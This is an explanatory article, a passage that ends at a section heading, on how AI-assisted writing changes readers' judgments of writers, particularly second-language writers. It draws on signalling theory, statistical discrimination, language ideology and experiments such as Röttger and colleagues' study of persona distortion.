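# How AI-Assisted Writing Changes the Way Readers Judge and Treat the Writer

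## What readers infer from writing, and where AI comes in

People now often use an AI system to help them write to employers, editors, landlords or officials. The system may correct a few sentences, rewrite a page or draft the whole text from notes. Text that someone sends as their own after such help is *AI-mediated writing*. The system is nearly always a large language model (LLM), software such as ChatGPT or Claude that produces and edits text. Researchers in communication, linguistics and computer science study how this help affects a reader's opinion of the writer, and whether the effect is the same for everyone.

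Take a nurse who grew up speaking another language and wants a job at a clinic. Her own message might run:

> Dear Ms. Hall, I am writing for the position of nurse which I have seen in your website. I work since six years in the emergency and I like very much to work with old people. I can come for interview any day after the 15.

If she asks a chatbot to correct the English, she gets something like this:

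> Dear Ms. Hall, I am writing about the nursing position I saw on your website. I have worked in emergency care for six years, and I very much enjoy working with older people. I can come for an interview any day after the 15th.

Or she types in a few notes and lets the chatbot write:

> Dear Ms. Hall, I am excited to apply for the nursing position at your clinic. With six years in fast-paced emergency settings, I bring sound clinical judgment and a genuine passion for elder care. I would welcome the chance to discuss how I can contribute to your team.

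Ms. Hall has never met the applicant. From the uncorrected message, she will probably infer that the applicant learned English late, and she may also guess, with much less evidence, at her schooling or her care with patient records. The corrected message has the same facts and almost no trace of another language. The drafted message adds a claim that she has sound clinical judgment, which she never mentioned, and omits the date she is free. It could make her look like a confident professional or, especially if Ms. Hall has read a dozen similar letters that week, like someone who did not bother to write it herself.

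### What readers take from prose

When two people communicate only by text, they learn about each other mostly from what each writes and how they write it. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) takes this point from older research on online contact. Readers use spelling and grammar to guess a writer's competence and education. A friendly greeting may make the writer seem warmer, and a consistent, detailed account may make them easier to trust. Unusual use of articles or verb tenses hints at where they come from.

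Some of these guesses are sound. The nurse's tenses are decent evidence about her English, but almost none about her nursing. In the American Society for Microbiology's *Linguistic Bias and the Science Lost in Translation* (2025), the microbiologist Gemma Reguera uses the term linguistic bias for cases where a person's language shapes what others think of their identity and, through that, of their skills. She quotes a comment from the society's archive of peer reviews that told authors to "recruit the help of a native speaker". The reviewer could have asked for clearer sentences without guessing who the authors were.

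Researchers most often measure such judgments with rating scales. After reading, participants rate how competent or trustworthy the writer seems, or how good the text is, on a scale such as 1 to 7. Questions about hiring intention come closer to behavior by asking participants how likely they would be to interview or employ the writer. In trust games, participants receive a sum of money and decide how much of it to pass to the writer. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the writer may return some of the money or keep it all, so participants who trust the writer put their own money at risk. Outside the laboratory, researchers can use records of what editors and employers decided. These measures can disagree, as when a manager thinks less of a nurse's letter but still hires the nurse because the ward is short of staff.

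### Bias against non-native English before AI

How much a writer can gain from AI polish depends partly on how much readers held the unpolished English against them. Scholars were arguing about this in academic publishing well before ChatGPT. In 2016, the applied linguist Ken Hyland argued that nobody had produced convincing direct evidence of injustice against scholars who write in a second language, and that reviewers can tell poor English from poor research. In *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020) listed eleven later studies of the question. They roughly sorted four as supporting the claim of injustice, two as not supporting it, and five as "maybe". None was an experiment. Scholars outside the English-speaking world may publish less partly because reviewers dislike their prose and partly because their institutions have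 less money, and interviews or publication counts cannot separate these causes.

Politzer-Ahles and his co-authors kept the science the same and varied the English. They took four real abstracts, on topics such as language assessment in bilingual children, and prepared two versions of each. One version followed the conventions of international academic English. For the other, a native Chinese speaker translated the abstract into Chinese, a second translated it back, and the researchers edited the result until its content matched the standard version and the English was understandable but visibly non-standard ("much of the research focused on" instead of "much research has focused on"). Scholars recruited through professional mailing lists, who were told nothing about the writers, rated each abstract's scientific quality on five levels, from "fundamentally unacceptable" to "top level of research".

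The non-standard versions got lower ratings (b = −1.34, p = .048). If b is in log-odds, as is usual for such models, the odds of reaching any given quality level were about a quarter as high for the non-standard versions. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if language made no difference, is just under the usual threshold of .05.

The estimate is much less certain than its size suggests. Of the 102 people who opened the survey, 37 rated all four abstracts and another 16 rated some. Because of a set-up error, half the participants saw every abstract in standard English, and only two of the four abstracts ever appeared in both forms. The gap was smaller and no longer significant among people who finished the survey (b = −0.94, p = .184). It was smaller still when the comparison was limited to the two abstracts that appeared in both forms (b = −0.72, p = .209),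 and one of those two showed no clear drop. The best evidence for the effect comes from a post hoc check. The two abstracts that did worse than the others in non-standard English did no worse when a different group read them in standard English, so weak content is unlikely to explain their lower ratings. The study did not test whether readers understood both versions equally well.

The result is statistically inconclusive, as the authors acknowledge. Every analysis points toward bias, but none gives a usable estimate of its size. The experiment also tested features of language, not groups of people. They deliberately made the English worse than that of most non-native writers whose work they knew, so a fluent non-native writer might be penalized much less, or not at all.

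### AI-mediated communication

By then other researchers had begun to ask what happens when software writes part of a message. Naaman, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, traces the idea of AI-mediated communication to about 2017 and a study of how much people trusted Airbnb hosts based on their written profiles. A 2019 paper by Jakesch and colleagues included a definition, and a 2020 article by Hancock and colleagues set out the field's research agenda. Hancock and colleagues define AI-mediated communication as communication between people in which a computational agent acts on behalf of one of them by modifying, augmenting or generating messages to achieve a communicative or interpersonal goal. The definition excludes talking to Siri, because no second person is involved, and ranking posts in a news feed, because that affects what people see without changing the messages.

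Their examples, such as Gmail's suggested replies, autocorrect and automatically inserted emoji, now look modest, but the dimensions they proposed have lasted better. *Magnitude* is how much the AI changes, from a spelling correction to a complete message, and it separates the nurse's corrected letter from the drafted one. *Autonomy* is how far the AI acts without the sender's supervision. They also distinguished the AI's goal, such as making the sender seem trustworthy or attractive. The amount of AI help also matters for the text itself. An experiment cited in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found that paragraph-level suggestions improved people's writing but made them feel less that the text was theirs. Sentence-level suggestions did not improve the writing.

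Close to half of American adults now write with AI at least occasionally. According to YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, the share who never do fell from 60% in August 2025 to 51% about a year later, while the share who do so at least weekly rose from 12% to 17%. Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. When the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked in March whether people had used AI for "writing something for you", which sounds more like drafting, 28% said yes.

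People who write with AI more often use it to polish text than to draft it, though drafting is not rare. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) reports that among Americans who write with AI, 45% have had it reword sentences and 32% have had it revise whole documents or messages. It also reports that 22% have had AI write entire documents or messages that they then edited, and 14% have sent such texts unedited. The share who had sent unedited texts was 8% in YouGov's August 2025 poll, but both figures come from subsamples of a few hundred people. ChatGPT usage shows a similar pattern. In June 2025, writing made up 40% of work-related messages, and about two-thirds of those writing messages involved existing text, according to a summary by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

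Estimates of how much text AI has written or edited vary with the method. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, reported 10% of English-language pages a month earlier. Both teams used the detection program Open Pangram. Pew counted the pages the program flagged, whereas Visokay's team also corrected for its misses and false alarms and weighted their sample to match the whole crawlable web. Web pages are a poor proxy for letters. Consumer complaints about financial companies are a closer one, and *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) attributes roughly 18% of the text in those complaints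 to LLM assistance by late 2024.

The highest figures come from science. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) compared how often words that LLMs favor appear in papers with how often pre-2023 trends predict they would. By December 2025, 89% of the biomedical papers in their collection showed signs of LLM help somewhere in the text. The estimate assumes that scientists have not picked up the vocabulary themselves. In astronomy, *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) gives 87% for the first half of 2026, including papers where an LLM only corrected the grammar in one section. For 2025 as a whole, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 37% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries had LLM help, compared with 72% from elsewhere.

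### Which effect, and for whom

Suppose several managers each read one version of the nurse's letter and rate her competence from 1 to 7, and other managers do the same for a colleague whose first language is English. The numbers are invented.

| Applicant | Own text | AI-polished, no label | AI-polished, labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-language writer | 4.2 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| First-language writer | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

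The nurse's rating rises by 1.0 point when AI improves her wording and the managers don't know about it. This change, which comes from the altered words alone, is the *text effect*. When a note tells managers that AI helped, her rating falls from 5.2 to 4.7 although every word is the same. Telling readers about AI help, by a note, label or statement, is *disclosure*, and the 0.5-point drop is the *disclosure penalty*. Researchers could correctly report that AI helps her if they studied only unlabeled letters, or that it hurts her if they compared only labeled and unlabeled copies of the polished letter. The sum of the two effects matters to the nurse, and in this example it leaves her half a point above her unaided text even after she discloses the help.

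Most real letters carry no label, so readers guess whether the writer used AI. *Suspicion* is a reader's belief, right or wrong, that a writer used AI when nobody has said so. Unlike the disclosure penalty, it can lower the rating of an honest writer who used no AI. Only a quarter of Americans told YouGov in April 2026 that they could always or usually tell AI text from human text. Suspicion also makes the text effect harder to interpret, because a manager who has seen no label may still suspect that the writer used a chatbot.

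Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, introduced the term *perceptual harm* for harm to a person from being thought to have used AI, whether or not they did. Their definition also requires that the harm differ between social groups. They look for group differences in three outcomes, each more consequential for the writer than the last: who is suspected of using AI, how readers then rate the work, and whether they would hire the writer. A group could fare worse on one of these and not on the others.

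A penalty that applies to everyone is a different finding from an *unequal penalty*, which is larger for some groups than for others. In the table, the label lowers both applicants' scores by 0.5, so the penalty is equal. If it had lowered the second-language writer's score to 4.3, she would have lost 0.9 and her colleague 0.5. Statisticians call that difference of 0.4 an interaction, meaning that the effect of the label depends on who the writer is. She would still score slightly above her unaided 4.2, so a group can face a larger penalty and still benefit overall from using AI. An equal penalty can also leave a writer worse off overall. In the table, the first-language writer drops from 5.0 to 4.8 and would have done better without the chatbot. Even an equal penalty has a greater total effect on a group whose members use AI more often, as the country figures from biomedicine suggest non-native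 writers do.

None of this yet establishes *discrimination*, which means treating a person worse because of the group they belong to or are thought to belong to. The nurse's unaided letter scores 0.8 below her colleague's, but the letters differ, so the prose could explain the gap. To isolate the effect of the group, a researcher has to keep the text the same and change the name on it. Bertrand and Mullainathan did this in 2004 by sending American employers matched résumés under names common among Black or white Americans. The employers called back fewer of the applicants with Black-sounding names.

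*Perceived discrimination*, a person's own report of being treated worse because of their group, is another kind of evidence. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues caution that scholars may find publishing in a second language hard partly because others have taught them to see their English as a deficit, and that finding it hard does not necessarily mean they publish less. People can just as easily fail to notice discrimination. If Ms. Hall never replies, the nurse cannot know whether a first-language writer with the same six years in emergency care would have heard back. The nurse may blame her English when the post was already filled, or assume other applicants were stronger when Ms. Hall passed her over because of her English.

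## Theories of how AI help could change judgments of the writer

Suppose Ms. Hall reads the nurse's polished letter and does not call her. She may think a good letter no longer proves anything. She may have relied on her beliefs about nurses from abroad, or disliked getting a chatbot's words instead of the applicant's. Or perhaps the smooth prose itself made her think of a foreigner. Economists have had theories about the first two explanations since the 1970s. Psychologists have looked more at effort and sincerity, and linguistic anthropologists at how people link language to social groups. The theories differ on whether AI help is good for someone like the nurse.

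### Writing as a costly signal

Employers cannot see how good an applicant is before hiring, so they go by what they can see. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) used *signals* for the things applicants can change, such as education, and *indices* for the things they cannot, such as race or sex. A signal separates strong applicants from weak ones only if producing it takes the strong less money, time or mental strain, because otherwise everyone would produce the same amount of it.

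Spence's example was about education, but it also applies to written applications. Suppose a weak applicant is worth 1 to the employer and a strong one 2. Writing an application of quality y takes a weak applicant y in effort, measured in the same units as pay, and a strong one half that. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose application reaches a quality of 1.2, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching that quality raises pay by 1, which is worth the strong applicant's effort of 0.6 but not the weak applicant's 1.2. The employer's belief that good applications come from good workers is therefore correct, even if the job involves no writing.

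Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) point out in *Undermining Mental Proof* that AI's effect on this arrangement depends on whose effort it reduces. If weak applicants can now write as easily as strong ones, the employer can no longer use applications to tell them apart. If AI halves the effort everyone needs, weak applicants still need more than strong ones. But an application of quality 1.2 now takes a weak applicant only 0.6 units of effort, so imitation is worthwhile, and the employer has to raise the bar above 2 before the weak give up again. Strong applicants can still clear it, but they have to put the effort they saved into a more impressive application.

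*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which AI saves weak applicants more effort than strong ones. A slightly better letter is no longer enough to distinguish a strong applicant. A much better one may take more effort than being recognized as strong is worth, and then both groups send the same letter. Even when employers can still tell the groups apart, the extra work can exceed the effort AI saves. Strong applicants do better with evidence that AI cannot easily supply, such as a supervised work trial, if the employer has time to offer one.

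When applications no longer distinguish strong applicants from weak ones, the employer can only pay everyone the average. If three-quarters of the applicants in Spence's example are weak, the average is 1.25, so weak applicants gain because they used to get 1, while strong ones lose because they used to net 1.4 after subtracting the effort of writing. If only half are weak, the average is 1.5 and strong applicants gain too. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, estimated a richer model using coding jobs on Freelancer.com from before LLMs, then simulated the same market with no information in the applications. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The simulation represents an extreme case and does not measure ChatGPT's actual effect.

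The nurse doesn't fit neatly into either group. Writing good English takes her more effort than it takes her colleague, for reasons unrelated to nursing. Spence noted that a signal can get easier to produce with one ability and not with another, as with prose. Ms. Hall may learn something about diligence by comparing the letters of two first-language applicants, but if she compares the nurse's letter with her colleague's, she learns mostly who grew up with English. AI help that made polished prose easy to produce would remove some information and also a source of error.

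AI can even make writing more informative about the writer's expertise. In the model in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026), the effect depends on whose texts AI improves most. Readers confuse novices with experts more often if AI brings novices' writing closer to experts', but they identify experts more easily if AI improves experts' writing much more than novices'. In the paper's experiments with job and startup pitches, access to ChatGPT raised readers' errors about who was an expert by 4–9% overall, but reduced them for senders from non-English-speaking countries. One plausible reason is that people who know the English terms of their field can steer and check a chatbot, while people who lack both the language and the expertise cannot.

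A reader may want to know about more than the writer's ability. Wojtowicz and DeDeo use the term *mental proof* for an observable action that certifies something unobservable about a person's mind, such as an intention or an understanding. Some mental proofs work because faking them would take too much time, effort or money, as in Spence. Others are *proofs of knowledge*, an idea from cryptography, in which a person shows they know something by doing what would be very hard without that knowledge. If the nurse described how she settles a confused patient at night, Ms. Hall once had reason to believe that she had done it, but now anyone can get that description from a chatbot.

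Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect people who have no other way to establish trust to lose the most, such as a student in a developing country without a working accreditation system. A thoughtful e-mail from that student to a professor abroad used to show ability and motivation, and could lead to mentorship. Once a minimal prompt produces an equivalent e-mail, the professor has little reason to answer, while a student from a well-known university can still point to the university. By this reasoning, AI could harm outsiders even while it improves their English, and could also harm those who never use it.

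### When readers fall back on the group

The less Ms. Hall learns from a letter, the more room there is for what she already believes about people like the applicant. *Statistical discrimination* is judging individuals partly by the average of their group because information about them is imperfect. The economist Edmund Phelps published a model of it in 1972, which Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated and criticized. The employer combines a score, such as a test result or here the quality of a letter, with the group's average:

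estimate = r × score + (1 − r) × believed group average

The weight r is the *reliability* of the score, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability rather than noise. If ability has a variance of 80 and noise has a variance of 20, r is 80/100, or 0.8. If the variance of the noise grows to 120, r falls to 80/200, or 0.4.

Suppose the nurse and her first-language colleague both send letters that score 70. Ms. Hall believes that first-language applicants average 60 and second-language applicants 50.

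| Applicant | Letter | Believed average | Estimate at r = 0.8 | Estimate at r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-language | 70 | 60 | 56 + 12 = 68 | 28 + 36 = 64 |
| Second-language | 70 | 50 | 56 + 10 = 66 | 28 + 30 = 58 |

The gap between two equally good letters grows from 2 points to 6 because Ms. Hall trusts the letters less and gives more weight to her beliefs about the groups. Those beliefs have not changed, and she is no more prejudiced than before.

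AI does not necessarily leave the nurse further behind her colleague than she was before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her unaided letter would have scored only 60. At the old reliability of 0.8, Ms. Hall would have put her at 58 and her colleague at 68. With AI, the nurse's letter reaches 70, but reliability drops to 0.4, and the estimates are 58 and 64. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6 only because her colleague loses 4 points. The nurse gains nothing, since the loss of trust exactly cancels her better score. If Ms. Hall also marks down all polished letters because she knows that polish now takes little effort, both applicants do worse. An experiment that compared only the two equally good letters would find a growing penalty for the nurse, while one that followed both applicants from before AI would find a shrinking gap.

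Ms. Hall can use a group average only if she can tell which group an applicant belongs to. If AI removes every sign of a second language and she sees no name, school or address, she has to use one average for everyone. With equal numbers in each group, that average is 55, and both applicants get 61.

An employer can also judge two groups differently when she believes their averages are the same. Suppose Ms. Hall thinks both groups average 60 but suspects that second-language applicants use chatbots more, so she gives their letters a reliability of 0.4 and everyone else's 0.8. If a letter scores 70, she rates a second-language applicant 64 and a first-language applicant 68. If it scores 50, she rates them 56 and 52 respectively. These differences cancel out across all applicants, but if an employer interviews only the highest-rated ones, the differences will mostly hurt second-language writers.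 Aigner and Cain describe this pattern for tests that predict ability less well in one group, and find it more relevant to college admissions than to most jobs.

Aigner and Cain did not think that statistical discrimination explained much of the wage gap between Black and white Americans. In their view, employers who misjudge a group overpay some workers and underpay others, and competitors who judge better drive those employers out of business. If employers are right about the group averages, each worker is paid what the available information justifies. Aigner and Cain refused to call this economic discrimination. They acknowledged, though, that an able worker from the lower-rated group still earns less than an equally able one from the other group, which is discrimination in the broader, non-economic sense.

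The argument from competition is weaker for letters than for wages. An employer who never answers a nurse's letter doesn't find out how good she is, as he would if he hired her. The same is true of a landlord or an editor who never answers a letter. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2025), in *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination*, cite evidence that people hold mistaken beliefs about groups, such as about the abilities of women and men on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. In their model, better information about individuals raises the average pay of a group that employers underestimate. If AI makes writing less informative, such a group should be worse off. But they also show that better information narrows the gap between two groups only under strict conditions, so worse information need not widen it.

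AI may change what readers believe about a writer's group, as well as how much they rely on those beliefs. According to *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (2025), AI output tends to make individuals seem closer to the average of their group, which can reinforce the stereotypes that employers then act on.

### When the writing was meant to show care

For some messages, readers care more about the writer's effort than the writer's ability. Suppose the nurse misses a night shift and a colleague has to cover it alone. In a good apology, according to a list that Wojtowicz and DeDeo take from Aaron Lazare's *On Apology*, the writer says who wronged whom, describes the incident in detail, recognizes the harm and affirms that the behavior broke a norm. A chatbot can produce all of this from a one-line prompt. If the colleague learns that the nurse used one, she no longer knows whether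 the nurse thought about what that night was like for her.

Part of this is still signalling. The applicants in Spence's example differ in how hard the signal is for them to produce, whereas people who apologize differ in how much they stand to gain. Someone who wants to keep the friendship is more willing to spend an evening on the apology than someone who doesn't care. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) apply three conditions for a credible signal to written messages: it should be hard to fake, be possible to verify, and require a sacrifice from the sender. A handwritten apology meets all three better than a text message does, and using AI makes a message meet each of them less well.

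The kind of help should matter a good deal. Glikson and Asscher found in 2023 that people judged an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the sender had relied heavily on AI. Wojtowicz and DeDeo report that light help, such as spelling and grammar correction, did not have these effects, presumably because the sender had still done the thinking. This is fairly good news for second-language writers, who may need help with their English but not with what to say. Readers may still judge them harshly, though, if they see only a label saying "written with AI" and assume heavy use.

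Readers may object to AI-assisted writing because it lacks effort or because it lacks authenticity. A message that lacks one usually lacks the other, but not always. A nurse might spend two hours with a chatbot, rejecting drafts of a message until one says what she means. A colleague who cares about effort should forgive her on learning this, but one who wants her own words may not, because the chatbot still wrote the sentences. Readers can also easily misjudge effort. Someone who finds typing slow or painful may put more work into a short message written with AI than somebody else puts into a long one.

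On this account, AI help should hurt judgments of the writer most in apologies, condolences and love letters, and hardly at all in a note to the landlord about a leaking tap. Job applications fall in between, since an employer may read a letter partly as evidence of interest in the job. The reader also has to know or suspect that AI was involved. In Zhu and Molnar's model, a reader who is unsure may form an impression between the one they would have if they knew the writer used AI and the one they would have if they knew the writer didn't.

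### Masking origin, or finding new signs of it

Many people hope that AI will remove the disadvantage second-language writers face. If readers mark down a text because it sounds foreign, as they appeared to do with the non-standard abstracts in Politzer-Ahles and colleagues' experiment, then a tool that removes the foreign-sounding features should remove the penalty. The writers furthest from standard English would gain the most. This hope also fits Spence's point that a characteristic people could in principle change may work like a fixed one if changing it takes more than it is worth. Native-sounding English took years to acquire, so how foreign a person's writing sounded was nearly fixed for most adults, but a chatbot lets them change it in seconds.

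Scholars of *language ideology*, the beliefs that connect ways of speaking and writing with kinds of people, have reason to doubt that this will be enough. Lepp and Smith (2025), in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, give the example of a reviewer who sees a plural noun without its s in an anonymous manuscript and guesses, perhaps wrongly, that the author is from another country. If the reviewer also associates that country with weak science, they are treating a missing letter as evidence about the research. Anonymous review does not prevent this, because the reviewer still sees the author's language.

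Lepp and Smith draw on the linguistic anthropologists Susan Gal and Judith Irvine, who hold that statements about language always involve positions on social life. They also draw on work in American schools by Nelson Flores and Jonathan Rosa, who argue that racialized students who change how they speak or write are still judged by "how they are heard by the white listening subject". If that is right, the students cannot fix this by changing their language, because much of the problem lies with the listener.

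This suggests that when AI removes the old signs that a writer belongs to a group, readers may find new ones. A chatbot corrects errors such as the missing s, but its smooth, generic prose can become a new sign, as when reviewers come to read "ChatGPT style" as foreign. Second-language writers who used a chatbot to remove traces of their first language would then have to remove traces of the chatbot too. First-language writers who used the same chatbot might escape suspicion, or readers might just think they were lazy.

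It is unclear how far new signs can replace old ones as clues about a writer. A missing s in an English plural was a fairly good clue that someone was writing in a second language, but chatbot prose is a poor one if almost everybody uses chatbots. A reader who cared about being right would eventually stop relying on it, but a reader who never learns who the writers were has little chance to discover that it is unreliable.

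### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

A reader can have several of these reactions at once, and nearly any of them could explain a lower rating for an AI-assisted letter. Changing one factor and keeping the rest the same is a better way to tell them apart.

If writing has lost value as a signal, good letters should predict callbacks less well than before, even when they have no AI label or were written without AI. Employers should also pay more attention to other evidence. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) reports both changes on Freelancer.com, where employers gave more weight to workers' reputations after the platform introduced a tool for writing cover letters. Resentment can't easily explain these changes, because employers could not see who had used the tool. The study doesn't show whether employers also relied more on national or ethnic stereotypes.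 Researchers could test this by repeating Bertrand and Mullainathan's name experiment and checking whether names matter more when readers trust the text less.

Another test is to give readers better evidence about the individual. If Ms. Hall marks the nurse down because she believes applicants who use AI are weaker on average, seeing the results of a supervised trial shift should bring her ratings of the two applicants closer together. The same results would do little to change a colleague's reaction to the apology for the missed night shift, because the colleague can know that the nurse is excellent at her job and still resent that a chatbot wrote the apology. Researchers can test for that resentment more directly by putting the same AI label on an apology and on a routine request, and then telling some readers how long the sender worked on the message.

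A study could separate language ideology from statistical discrimination by asking readers to rate the clarity of identical English texts under different names. A group average can help readers guess at nursing skill, which they cannot see, but it should not affect how they rate the clarity of a paragraph they can read. If they still found the same English less clear under a foreign name, they would be perceiving something that is not in the text, which would point to language ideology. That result would count against the levelling hope. The hope would be well supported if polishing both applicants' letters closed the gap between them with the names still visible, and only moderately supported if the gap closed only when the names were hidden.

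Some findings will still be ambiguous. Kadoma and colleagues found that readers suspected men more than women of using AI, particularly when the text had an AI-like style. Readers may believe that men use AI more, which would be statistical discrimination, or they may interpret the same sentences differently depending on who they think wrote them. Asking readers what share of men and of women they think use AI would help distinguish between these explanations.

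## Experiments in which readers do not know AI was used

Researchers can measure the text effect by collecting two texts from the same person, one unaided and one AI-assisted, and showing them to readers without mentioning AI. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*, with nearly 3,000 British writers and 20,000 readers across five studies. They use the term *persona distortion* for a systematic change in what readers believe about a writer's opinions, personality or identity.

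### Two paragraphs from each writer

The main study ran in June and July 2025 with 1,501 writers, who resembled the UK adult population in age, gender and race. Each writer responded to three political propositions, for example that the UK should make Covid-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI model (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then wrote a paragraph based on only the rating, only the bullet points or only the writer's paragraph. The writer edited the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then chose between it and their own paragraph.

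Another 10,017 people read ten paragraphs each and rated them on 29 attributes. Some attributes concerned the text, such as its clarity, and others concerned the writer's likely emotions, personality, age, race or income. Nobody told the readers who wrote each paragraph or that AI might be involved. The main analysis leaves out the 16% of cases in which writers clearly preferred their own paragraph, since those writers would probably not have sent the AI paragraph. Including those cases gives similar results.

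The effect depended on how much of the writing the AI did. On the twenty attributes with a 0–100 scale, AI changed ratings by an average of 10.2 points when it was given only the writer's number and had to supply the reasons itself. It changed them by 9.8 points when it worked from bullet points, 5.9 when it was asked to "improve" writers' full paragraphs, and 4.5 when it was asked to "rewrite" them. The study's main results combine all these kinds of help, so they probably overstate what the nurse would gain from having a finished letter corrected.

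### More confident, better educated and more often native

Readers found the AI-assisted paragraphs far more informative (+22.7 points) and clearer (+9.0). The writers seemed more confident (+7.4), more optimistic (+9.5), friendlier (+4.5), more extreme in their politics (+4.3) and slightly less angry (−3.2). The changes in all 29 attributes were statistically significant, but with 2.9 million ratings even a trivial change can be significant, so the sizes of the changes matter more.

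For the writer's background, the researchers report *odds ratios*. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. If a reader would take 60% of writers for native speakers of English, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. AI help multiplied the odds of being taken for a native speaker by 4.1, which would raise 1.5 to about 6.15, or 86%. The table applies each odds ratio to the same invented starting point of 60%.

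| What readers believed about the writer | Odds ratio | 60% would become |
|---|---|---|
| Native speaker of English | 4.1 | 86% |
| Above a given level of education | 5.3 | 89% |
| Above a given level of income | 4.4 | 87% |
| White | 1.1 | 62% |

The size of the increase depends heavily on the starting share. If readers already took 90% of writers for native speakers, the same odds ratio of 4.1 would raise the share only to 97%. AI help also made writers seem much better off and better educated, but its effect on whether readers thought they were white is small from any starting share.

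AI also made the writers seem more alike. On 22 of the 29 attributes, ratings varied less for the AI-assisted paragraphs than for the unaided ones. The standard deviation of perceived confidence, for example, fell from 24.1 to 20.5 while the average rose. This suggests that the weakest writers changed most, since writers who already sound confident have less room to improve. Part of the narrowing could also come from readers agreeing more with each other about AI text.

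The study does not establish that second-language writers gain the most, because it reports effects for all writers together and does not separate them by actual race, first language or disability. The sample resembles the UK population, so most people in it were presumably native speakers, and some of the shift toward "native" may have corrected readers' wrong guesses. Overall, though, Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance made readers' impressions less accurate when compared with what the writers said about themselves.

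A job letter also differs from a political paragraph. Better prose cannot add to the nurse's six years in emergency care, and an applicant with a job at stake may check a draft more carefully than a paid study participant. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may write differently, although the three tested came from competing companies and had nearly equal average effects. The results also apply only to readers who have no particular reason to think about AI. Trust tends to fall when readers learn that a writer used AI, and Hohenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that people judged a chat partner more harshly if they suspected the partner of using suggested replies.

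### What writers accept, and what they say they want

The writers could correct how the AI paragraphs portrayed them, but they edited only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly by a few words. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. Convenience doesn't explain this preference well, because by then they had already written their own paragraph.

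The writers were less enthusiastic when asked directly. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how okay they were with each change, they averaged 81 for AI making their writing seem clearer and 35 for it making their politics seem more extreme. They also generally disliked the idea of AI changing their apparent emotions or demographic background, though it did both. These averages don't show how views differed between writers. For example, a nurse who has lost jobs over her English might feel differently from a native speaker about AI making her sound like one.

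The writers may not have realized how the AI was changing readers' impressions of them. To test this, the researchers recruited another 669 writers and showed some of them pop-up warnings, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI text or preferred it. None of the warnings mentioned demographics, so writers might still have reacted if they had learned that readers would think they were richer than they are.

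The researchers then tried to change the AI's output in a study with 769 writers and 2,543 readers. They focused on political extremity, which AI raised by 7.4 points in this study without any intervention. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance reduced the increase to 6.2 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. *Reranking* worked better. The model wrote ten candidate paragraphs, and software trained on the earlier reader ratings picked the one it predicted would seem about as extreme as the writer's own text. This reduced the increase to 3.4 points.

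But the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%. Reranking also removed about a quarter of the gains in perceived confidence and clarity, because readers tend to see confident, clear writers as more extreme. Nobody has tried the same method on perceived nativeness or class. If readers also associate these traits with clarity, a tool that left the nurse recognizable as a second-language writer might not make her writing seem as clear as she wanted.

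### Trust with money at stake

Readers risk no money when they rate a writer, so Röttger and colleagues also had 802 readers play four rounds of a trust game. In each round, readers saw a different paragraph and decided how much of a fresh 20p to pass to its author. They were told that the author would get three times that amount. If a reader passes on 10p, the author gets 30p. The reader ends up with 25p if the author returns half of that, and with 10p if the author returns nothing.

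Readers gave authors 1.56p more of their 20p, or about 8%, when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The researchers had chosen pairs of paragraphs from the main study so that AI had changed readers' impressions a lot in half of the pairs and only a little in the other half. AI-assisted authors received 2.49p more where the change was large and 0.58p more where it was small. A fifth study, with 7,996 readers, found the same pattern for persuasion. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 2.87 points further than unaided ones where AI had changed impressions a lot, but had no detectable advantage where the change was small.

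The study is good evidence that readers who don't know about the AI trust its users more, but weaker evidence about why. The researchers didn't randomly assign how much AI changed a writer's image, and the pairs with large changes probably include many in which the unaided paragraph was poor. Readers may have trusted the better paragraph because it was clear and gave good reasons, not because its writer seemed educated or like a native speaker. The game also doesn't show whether the extra trust was deserved, because the writers didn't decide how much to return. The researchers paid every reader one and a half times the amount that reader had passed on.

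### Texts by second-language and dyslexic writers

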